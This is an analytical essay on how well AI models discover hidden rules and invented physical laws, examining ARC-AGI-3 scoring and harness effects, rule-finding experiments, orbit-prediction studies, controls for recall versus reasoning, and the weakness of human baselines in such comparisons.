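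Zhang's results allow a fairer comparison, because a model that has passed the induction and formulation stages is in much the same position as one that has been told the law. In the F = mv world, all nine trials that reached that point also passed the prediction stage. In the Aristotelian world, six of eight did, and one of the two failures was Claude's answer about the feather. In Decay World, none of the three did.

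So models can usually apply a simple law once they have it, even when it contradicts their training. Finding the law is harder. Decay World may be an exception, because the model must apply one rule to heat, spin and orbits, each of which has its own familiar formula. Three trials are too few to tell. A better test would state the 1% rule outright, drop the word ban and ask the same four numerical questions many times. Wrong ratios on the pendulum, tea and flywheel questions would then be much stronger evidence of relapse, because the model could no longer have inferred the wrong rule.

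## Do puzzles with unknown rules outside physics give the same picture?

Some tests outside physics also require models to find hidden rules. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

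### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and the grid changes in response. A model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal.

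The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and bouncing. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks, because the score depends on how many actions it took. If people typically need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human baseline. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions, and a model gets through three of them:

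| Level | Share of the game's score | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 80 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | Not reached | 0% |

The model completes three of the five levels but scores about 11% for the game. If it completed only the first level of every such game, using a little under four times the baseline number of actions, it would score 0.5%.

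The foundation squares the ratio to penalise blind search, which had worked fairly well in a 2025 preview of the test. The preview ranked systems mainly by the number of levels they completed, and a system could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The two best entries in the preview tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination, and the winner completed 18 levels. Such a system can finish a level without knowing the rules. In the released test, the foundation stops a model at five times the baseline for a level, so blind search earns almost nothing.

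### Can people really solve every game?

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. It paid members of the public to play them at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with no instructions and one attempt each. A game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten completed every level.

The 100% is therefore the share of games that people could solve, not the share of players who solved them. A game counts as solvable even if eight of its ten players fail, although six or more solved many of the games. The figure is also partly a result of selection, because the foundation tested 414 candidate games and sent any that fewer than two people could finish back to their developers for changes.

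The baseline is also demanding because it is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's play logs that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes one likely. Someone who completed every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%.

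### The rise in scores

The table shows how the best official score has changed. The first figure comes from the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper.

| Model | Date of the result | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7 |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% probably means that it roughly matched the baseline on the levels it completed but left some others unfinished. It could also have earned that score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than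 people even when they won.

GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest it was working out rules. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next, in a shorthand it made up for each game.

In November 2026, the Brazilian technology site TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) that a newer OpenAI model was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be 37 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness, but only 0.1 points higher than its best score, which came from a different harness.

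### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

OpenAI examined the effect of the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids. In a long game, the model lost the record of its early experiments as well as its reasons for trying them.

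OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. OpenAI used the 25 public games, whereas official scores come from a private set that the foundation made harder. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

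Chollet replied that harnesses built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, were off limits. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra's scores, in per cent, were as follows:

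| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Standard score measures whether a model can both learn a game and write down everything it will need later, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well it learns the game when its developer's software handles most of the memory. This difference may explain why GPT-6 Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness can keep.

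TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-6 Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because they come from different harnesses. Both points are right, but the headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same two settings, and on easier games, so the newer model accounts for a large part of the improvement.

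Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger criticism, that GPT-6 Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter, which manages the model's memory and gives it no hints about the games. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking between moves.

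*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the Strands Agents software team, reports that Claude Opus 5 got that score with the team's custom harness. The result probably comes from the public games, since the foundation restricts access to the private ones. A high score on the public games proves little, because the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

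A custom harness that works on one game may not work on another. With a harness that Duke University researchers built, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. ARC Prize reported that a leading entrant in its 2026 competition also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official ranking.

In the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Blind search can't explain that result, but training on large numbers of similar games might. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test. To reduce the risk, it made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones, but that can't rule out such training.

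### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding tools compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not its role in the game. They also mistook games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Sometimes they completed a level without working out why they had won.

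This last problem occurred in a game code-named ka59, which has two characters and two target outlines. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions even though it wrongly believed that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. By then, Claude Opus 4.7 had turned its false belief into a plan to fill each target by clicking on it, and it never recovered. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the targets and saw that it could switch characters, but it never committed to a plan.

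ARC Prize concludes that Claude Opus 4.7 settled too quickly on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. OpenAI's later findings cast some doubt on the diagnosis of GPT-5.5, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move may keep reopening questions it has already answered. ARC Prize also had to take GPT-5.5's explanations from separate runs with a different set-up, because the normal one did not return them. Lost reasoning is a less convincing explanation for Claude Opus 4.7's failure in ka59, since the model carried the same wrong idea from one level to the next.

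### An early test with lists of numbers

Models had shown a similar weakness in *Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from early 2025 that adapts a classic test by the psychologist Peter Wason. Eleven models each tried to discover ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. For each rule, a model saw three lists that obeyed it. The model could then propose five lists at a time, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which ones obeyed the rule.

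For one rule, the examples were 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18; then 7, 7, 14, 21; and then 4, 4, 8. Each number after the first is either a repeat of the number before it or the sum of the two before it. But the examples also fit a simpler rule, that every number is a multiple of the first. Testing 5, 5, 15 would distinguish the two rules because only the simpler one allows it, while testing 5, 5, 10 would be useless because both allow it.

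On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Four models found none, five found one each, o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Apart from basic errors such as badly formatted answers, the main cause of failure was confirmation bias. The models kept proposing lists that fit their hypothesis, despite repeated instructions in the prompt to try to disprove it. When a result contradicted the hypothesis, some added a special case to it instead of giving it up.

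This is weak evidence even about the models of that time. Each model had one try per rule, and about a quarter of the attempts failed because of invalid formatting. Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged all the answers, including its own. Some of the rules may also have appeared in the models' training data, and the models did unexpectedly well on a variant of a famous number sequence. The authors solved all four puzzles they set one another, but describe this as too informal to count as a human baseline.

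They planned a larger experiment, more like the tests with invented physics. They would generate small worlds at random, with made-up names for the objects, their properties and the operations on them. A model might have to discover, for example, that "splorficating" a "zorple" doubles its "zibblosity". The project was due to run until April 2025, but its results do not appear to be public.

### How much carries over to physical laws?

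Like the physics tests, ARC-AGI-3 and *Numberwang* require a model to form a hypothesis, choose how to test it and revise it when it fails. The models also fail in similar ways. Claude Opus 4.7 stuck with its theory about clicking in ka59 much as it stuck with the idea of a constant force in the oscillator world of DiscoverPhysics. Better record-keeping helps in both kinds of test. GPT-5.6 Sol improved in the games when it could keep its reasoning, and GPT-5.5 passed far more of the DiscoverPhysics worlds with Zhao and colleagues' harness for tracking rival hypotheses.

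However, the games leave out much of what makes a physical law hard to find. Their rules concern moves on a grid, so a player never has to tell an exponent of 1.5 from one of 2. ARC Prize notes that the games are also deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A single unexpected result can therefore refute a rule. In DiscoverPhysics, by contrast, measurements contain errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 dismissed real effects as noise.

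*Numberwang* has exact arithmetic rules and no noise or unseen causes. A game may track things that the grid doesn't show, but the foundation describes nothing like the invisible particles in the dark matter world. The games also signal when a player has completed a level, whereas a wrong physical law can fit every measurement so far.

Some models score far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on tests of unfamiliar physical laws. In the spring of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 but solved Starburst in era 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% but passed 26% of its runs in DiscoverPhysics. Models that could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games could already discover some unfamiliar laws, so the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5% to 62.7% exaggerates how much models have improved at finding rules in general.

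Conversely, GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered the games but usually failed to discover the altered law in the free-exploration test, even with clues. One reason may be that a player can win a game without stating its rules.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is therefore strong evidence that models have become better at learning simple, exact rules by acting on what they can see. It is much weaker evidence that they can find a quantitative law from noisy data or a law that involves a hidden cause. Running GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished worlds of DiscoverPhysics would test those abilities more directly.

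## How can reasoning be told apart from recall and curve fitting?

A model that submits the right law for the F = mv world may have inferred it from the observations. It may also have remembered a similar law, fitted a flexible curve that matches the data without capturing the rule behind them, or practised on many puzzles of the same kind. An examiner can separate these explanations by changing the test:

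| Explanation of a success | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from the observations | Change the hidden law and keep everything else the same | The answer changes to match the new law |
| Recall of a similar law | Withhold the observations, or replace the variables' names with meaningless symbols | The model succeeds without observations, or fails without the names |
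| A flexible fit | Ask about conditions far from the measured ones, or about a different quantity | The predictions go wrong |
| Practice on the same kind of test | Use a new test with a different format | The score falls |

Zheng and colleagues control for recall by running models without data, and *PhysGym* does so by hiding variable names. But a model that had practised on thousands of altered formulas could pass both controls, because it would have learned a general way to find exponents. Whether that counts as reasoning is partly a matter of definition, since people learn methods through practice too. An examiner can still test what range of problems the method works on.

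### Changing details that shouldn't matter

A solver with a general method should do equally well when only irrelevant details change. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* by telling models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asking how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself.

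When a model is asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, changing the numbers of brothers and sisters doesn't affect the difficulty, but it can expose a shortcut. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers gets the right answer, three. If she has four brothers and one sister, the same shortcut gives four instead of two.

GPT-4's accuracy was close to 0% with one pair of numbers and close to 100% with another, in 60 tries with each pair. The models tested showed no such swings on easier questions about the same family, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has, so trouble reading the text or adding small numbers didn't cause the swings. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy still varied a lot. All these models are old by late 2026, so the method now matters more than the scores.

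Nezhurina and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from failing the Alice problems to solving most of them after training on similar problems. Someone who saw only the later score might have credited the model with a general ability.

An examiner could apply the same control to an invented law by keeping F = mv and changing the masses, the units or the direction of the push. A model that finds the law for a sledge but not for a barge has at best an unreliable method. The failure wouldn't show that the model has no method, since GPT-4 solved one version of the Alice problem almost every time.

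### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A flexible fit is harder to detect because, as in some DiscoverPhysics runs, it can predict motion well without explaining it. In the early 17th century, for example, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions but not to explain their motion. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things.

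Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The network had 109 million adjustable values. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

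The network was then trained briefly on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, and was given the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. If what it had learned earlier was organised around Newton's law, it should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems. They also used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the forces that the network predicted. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples:

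| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas leave out distance. The second can only vary between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force on a planet would be about 20,000 times as strong in the closest simulated orbits as in the farthest. The formulas are best understood as summaries of bad predictions. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any numbers it is given, so the network may not contain a cosine law.

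To check that the task was possible, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. The program predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So neither the formula search nor the number of examples explains the model's failure.

This program had an advantage, though, because it received the planet's mass directly. The transformer saw only positions and could not work out the mass from them. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. A solver that knew the inverse-square rule could have calculated the other forces from those two. They also trained a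 transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion carries information about both masses. This time the formula was m₁/e^r, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without learning the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until nearly every move they predicted was legal. When one of these networks had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept mostly only the information it needed, roughly, to predict a move.

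### Does the same hold for frontier models?

The main objection to the orbit study is that a small network trained only on orbits may not behave like a frontier model. Frontier models are far larger, and their training text includes Newton's law and many examples of people using it. They can also write out intermediate steps and run programs. The objection is sound. The study proves that a model can predict extremely well without knowing the law, but it can't show that a frontier model is unable to infer a physical law.

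Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, then asked it to fill in the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to them were simpler than those fitted to the transformer's predictions, though the researchers warn that differences in the set-up might explain this.

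This is a partial reply at best, because the failure has several possible causes. In the published example, the planet ends up about 5% closer to the sun, so an inverse-square force rises by 11% and a 1/r force by 5%. The ten known values were precise enough to distinguish the two. But a model also had to recognize that a law might connect the numbers, do the arithmetic and write out 450 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with the easy laws in NewtonBench, where it was told there was a law to find, which suggests that it could infer a force law under better conditions.

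Another reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), argues that the transformer failed to find Newton's law because of how it was trained. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together in space. It never learned this well, and a network that can't work out distances accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on them.

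Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, its internal values closely tracked the shape of the ellipse, consistent with Kepler's description of orbits. With only two, they tracked the gravitational force in Newton's description almost perfectly. The network that received 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the more Newtonian one.

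The result with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that sees only the current and previous positions must estimate acceleration to predict the next position well, and acceleration is equivalent to force in this simulation. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. They showed that the failure in the original study was avoidable, but they used their knowledge of the law to avoid it.

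### What a failure can mean

When a solver proposes a wrong law, the reason is as unclear as when it proposes a right one. The solver may be unable to infer laws, or something else may have stopped it before that ability mattered.

| Explanation of a failure | Control |
|---|---|
| Poor experiments | Supply data that an expert has chosen |
| Lost context | Shorten the problem, or let the model keep its notes and reasoning |
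| Weak arithmetic | Provide a calculator or a program that fits constants |
| Low effort | Raise the reasoning setting, or make the model use its full budget |
| Data that don't determine the answer | Give the same data to people or to a conventional program |
| No inference | Apply all the controls above and see whether the failure persists |

Researchers can conclude that a model is unable to infer a law only by ruling out other explanations for its failure, and few studies rule out many. Starburst's shorter games test whether the length of the task explains the failure, and the comparison of two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 tests whether lost context does, but neither tests the other explanations in the table.

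An informal experiment in Panchekha's *Can LLMs accelerate science?* shows how hard it is to interpret a single failure. Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a planet like Mars, as seen from a planet like Earth. To prevent ChatGPT Pro from recalling astronomy, he described the data as readings from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had tried a version in which the planets circle the sun, but it never arrived at elliptical orbits.

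The disguise blocked recall, but it also removed information that Kepler had. Kepler knew he was looking at directions in the sky from a moving Earth, while the model had to discover that two of its columns were angles on a sphere. Panchekha concedes that hiding this may have made the task too hard, although his overall impression is still that the model fell short. Repeating the test with the angles explained, or giving the same disguised file to a few physicists, would help show whether the disguise made the task too hard.

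Ordinary physics can serve as a control too. In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) placed seven models in a simulator that follows the usual laws of mechanics, but made them measure the quantities they needed. In one type of task, the model must find which of several balls is hollow. A thin-walled hollow ball takes about 9% longer than a solid one to roll down the same slope, but even a model that knows the textbook formula has to set up the roll and time it.

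The models solved between 25% and 67% of the 105 scenes. They reached up to 80% on simple questions about a single concept, but most fell below 30% on the hardest single-concept problems, where each measurement depends on the previous one. To measure friction, for example, a model may have to tilt a ramp repeatedly to find the angle at which a block starts to slide. Finding that angle is harder than calculating the coefficient of friction, which is the tangent of the angle. If the block starts to slide at 21.8°, the coefficient is tan 21.8°, or 0.40.

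Chan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models answering too early, exploring inefficiently and using the simulator's results inconsistently. The exact percentages are uncertain, because each category has only 5 to 15 scenes and a model that runs out of turns gets no credit for what it has worked out. Still, models that struggle to measure familiar quantities will also struggle with invented laws, whether or not they can reason about those laws. The cleanest comparison would be to run each scene once with real physics and once with an altered law, and attribute only the difference in results to the altered law.

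### Can we see reasoning in what a model writes?

Researchers can examine the written record of a run instead of inferring the process from the answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, on tasks from eight scientific areas. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mostly required following a procedure. Others required testing hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid or to work out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

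For a balanced sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and marked which steps depended on which. In a check on 25 records, its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another.

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The model never updated a belief | 71% |
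| It collected evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It supported one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

The 68% is the share of records in which the model ignored evidence, and it may be much higher than the share of evidence ignored. If one lapse is enough for a record to count and each record contains ten results, a model that overlooks about one result in nine would reach 68%. The rate was also higher in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), so the overall figure overstates the problem in hypothesis testing, where it matters most. The 26% is a share of all the records, including any in which the model's first idea was right and nothing refuted it.

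Even 60% is a poor result for tasks that depend on evidence, and it fits the failures in NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics, where models kept laws that their own data contradicted. Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that the fault lies in the models and that a better harness can't repair it, since the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But they compared only two general-purpose harnesses, which differ mainly in how the model writes its actions. Zhao and colleagues' results with GPT-5.5 show that a harness designed for discovery can help much more.

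The harness also affects what a model writes down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an AI system that planned its own work proposed and tested hypotheses but never explicitly stated a belief and revised it. When a stricter procedure required it to record its belief in each hypothesis and link every change to evidence, it did so. Some of the belief updates missing from ordinary records may therefore have happened without the model writing them down.

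The opposite error is also possible, because a model can write that a result refutes its hypothesis and then give the answer it would have given anyway. An examiner could test for this by changing only the evidence. In the earlier example of a steady push, some runs would receive distances of 12 and 24 after four and eight seconds, as F = mv predicts, and others would receive 24 and 96, as F = ma predicts. If the model submits the same law in both cases, it didn't use the distances, whatever it wrote about them. Sreekumar and Boddeti's swapped videos were a test of this kind.

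Human scientists might not score well either. Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt to the task, but they report no human records for comparison. Peter Wason's number puzzle, the basis of *Numberwang*, became famous because many people tested only examples that fit their first guess. Ríos-García and colleagues also point out that peer review, replication and concern for reputation help keep scientists disciplined, which suggests that individual scientists may fall short without them. Researchers could ask chemists and engineers to think aloud during the same tasks and label the transcripts in the same way. Until somebody does, we know from the percentages how models fall short of an ideal, but not whether they do worse than people.

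### What strong evidence would need

A convincing demonstration that a model had inferred a novel law would combine several of these controls:

- several worlds that look alike but obey different laws, one of them familiar, so that the right answer depends on the observations
- runs without observations, to measure how much the model can guess
- predictions well outside the measured conditions, along with a statement of the law that markers judge by a published rule
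- many runs with a fixed number of attempts, in which irrelevant details change
- results from people and from a conventional fitting program that had the same data
- for any claim that a model can't infer the law, further runs with well-chosen data, calculation tools, preserved notes and high reasoning effort

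## What does it mean to say a model reasons like a "dumb person"?

Starburst's creator, Lenthall-Cleary, first judged language models by comparing them with people. In late 2024, Lenthall-Cleary suspected that a model could get through the game's easiest eras without any new reasoning, "even novel reasoning at the level of a dumb person". The phrase is an informal insult and doesn't correspond to any psychological term, score or percentile.

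The best models of the time solved the game only in eras 16 and 17, which Lenthall-Cleary believed most people could solve. Either the models recognised something familiar from their training and so showed no reasoning, or they reasoned and their scores put them roughly level with a person of low ability. Lenthall-Cleary could therefore rank the models low without knowing how they had found the answer.

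Both branches, though, depend on assumptions about people that nobody had tested. The first assumes that most people would have got further than the models did, and the second that a person and a model with the same score have about the same ability.

### Where the labels come from

By April 2026 Lenthall-Cleary had described several eras in terms of the kind of person who might solve them.

| Earliest era solved | Lenthall-Cleary's description | Reported human result |
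|---|---|---|
| Early in 4 | The best human geniuses | None |
| 5 | An "inspired" playthrough | One friend, Ethan |
| 6 | "Highly intelligent and competent" | Gaboriault |
| 9 | Well above an ordinary smart person | None |
| 10 | "Somewhat smart or ordinary smart" | None |
| 16 and 17 | At most a "dumb person" | None |
| 20 | Trivial for almost everyone | None |

Only two rows are based on a person's result, and both are near the top. Lenthall-Cleary reports no person who needed the seven easiest eras, so the published accounts include no game played by the kind of "dumb person" in the comparison.

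The other labels are one person's impressions. In *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a speculative post from 2025, Lenthall-Cleary explains that the Starburst results had been converted "intuitively" to a scale from 1 to 5. The conversion came long before Lenthall-Cleary compared the ratings with other measurements, so nobody could have adjusted the ratings to improve the match.

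Impressions of intelligence can be badly wrong. *Study finds discrepancy between self-perceived and actual intelligence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes research by Furkan Atmaca and Mustafa Baloğlu in which most participants rated themselves above average and their ratings were not associated with their scores on a 16-question test. People can guess a stranger's intelligence somewhat better than chance, but they would need to be far more accurate than that to say which era an ordinary smart person would reach.

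Before Starburst, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault compared friends' scores on an earlier test, the CRIE, with ratings of how intelligent each friend seemed. Lenthall-Cleary judged the CRIE mediocre.

The fault could equally have been in the test, the ratings or the sample. If 15 people took a test whose true correlation with perceived intelligence was 0.5, chance alone could make the observed correlation anything from about 0 to 0.8. If the friends were also similar in ability, both the test and the ratings would have had little difference to measure. The CRIE is therefore weak evidence on whether the intuitions behind the Starburst labels are sound.

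### What can a handful of players establish?

Lenthall-Cleary doesn't say which player each of the three timed playthroughs (12, 14 and 48 hours) belongs to, and gives the era for only two of them. Another friend, Ryan, had suggested that ChatGPT might solve the game as early as Gaboriault did, but backed off that suggestion after playing it himself. Lenthall-Cleary doesn't report how far Ryan got.

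Two people found the laws without the map that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed, so the earlier eras contain enough evidence for at least some solvers. The results also show that the best models of April 2026 were behind at least two people.

Two people are too few to show what share of the population would beat the model. Even if Lenthall-Cleary had picked them at random and both had beaten it, we could be 95% confident only that more than 22% of the population would. But the two were friends of someone who designs intelligence tests, and they were willing to spend at least 12 hours on a puzzle. Patience also affects the score, since a player who gets bored may guess early or wait for an easier era.

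To find out whether a model ranks with people of low ability, researchers would need a sample that includes such people. If 50 randomly chosen adults played and the model beat five of them, its true rank would probably lie between the 3rd and the 22nd percentile. If each adult took the average time of the three playthroughs, the study would require about 1,200 hours of play. The two-hour companion game would require 100 hours, so a small grant could pay for a first distribution of human results on a game of this kind.

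The closest thing to a percentile for "ordinary smart" comes from a work of fiction, *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025). It imagines the next few years of AI, in which models approach the level of an "ordinary smart person" and then struggle to pass it. By spring 2027 in the story, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, which would put those models at an IQ of about 126. *A Medium Scenario* says it will be wrong about details, and it doesn't connect the 4% figure to Starburst eras.

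If "ordinary smart" means something like that in Starburst too, the best affordable models went from the level of a "dumb person" to the top tenth or so of the population in less than a year and a half. Such a fast jump calls for caution, because *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that in chess, Go and other tasks, computers typically took decades to get from mediocre human level to genius level. Language models may have improved faster, or the old label may have been too low or the new one too high. We can't tell which without players in the middle and lower eras.

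### The case for testing a whole range of people

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault themselves make a good case against resting a comparison on so little. Most tests of AI report a single figure for "human performance", if they report one at all, and an average doesn't tell us how much people vary. Suppose the average person scores 50 and a model scores 60, which is 20% better. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the model is at about the 60th percentile when the standard deviation is 40 points and about the 98th when it is 5.

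Ideally, they write, test designers would measure a representative sample of the population and record how scores vary with factors such as age, education and IQ. For a test that most people would fail completely, such as one of advanced mathematics, they recommend separate distributions for groups like undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers. At a minimum, they want results for two people or groups at different points in the range, with an honest estimate of where each one falls. Starburst barely meets that minimum, since its two reported players are both near the top.

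Their main example of a misleading figure is the human score for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles from the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3. Its makers reported that a human panel scored 100%, meaning that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two tries. The average person solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and a puzzle counted as attempted if the person looked at it for more than five seconds. Participants had limited time, earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so they had an incentive to skip puzzles that looked hard.

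Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault conclude that the fair average lies between 0 and 66%. It must be above zero because people solved every puzzle, but the two are right that the published figures can't narrow the range any further. Their underlying point also holds for Starburst. The same model can look clever or stupid depending on which people a designer chooses to represent humanity.

They trace the habit of quoting one figure partly to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that require a system to do "anything humans can". No single person can do everything that some human can, so the definition effectively requires matching the best person at each task. People then call that level "human performance", as if it were typical.

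### When do equal scores mean equal ability?

A full human distribution would show which people a model ties with. It wouldn't show that the model has the same ability as those people. For that, the test also needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that anyone with a given level of the ability has the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, if X is the score, θ the ability and g the group,

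P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

When this fails, two test-takers can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose a test is meant to measure reasoning, but knowledge also helps, so that the score equals reasoning plus half of knowledge:

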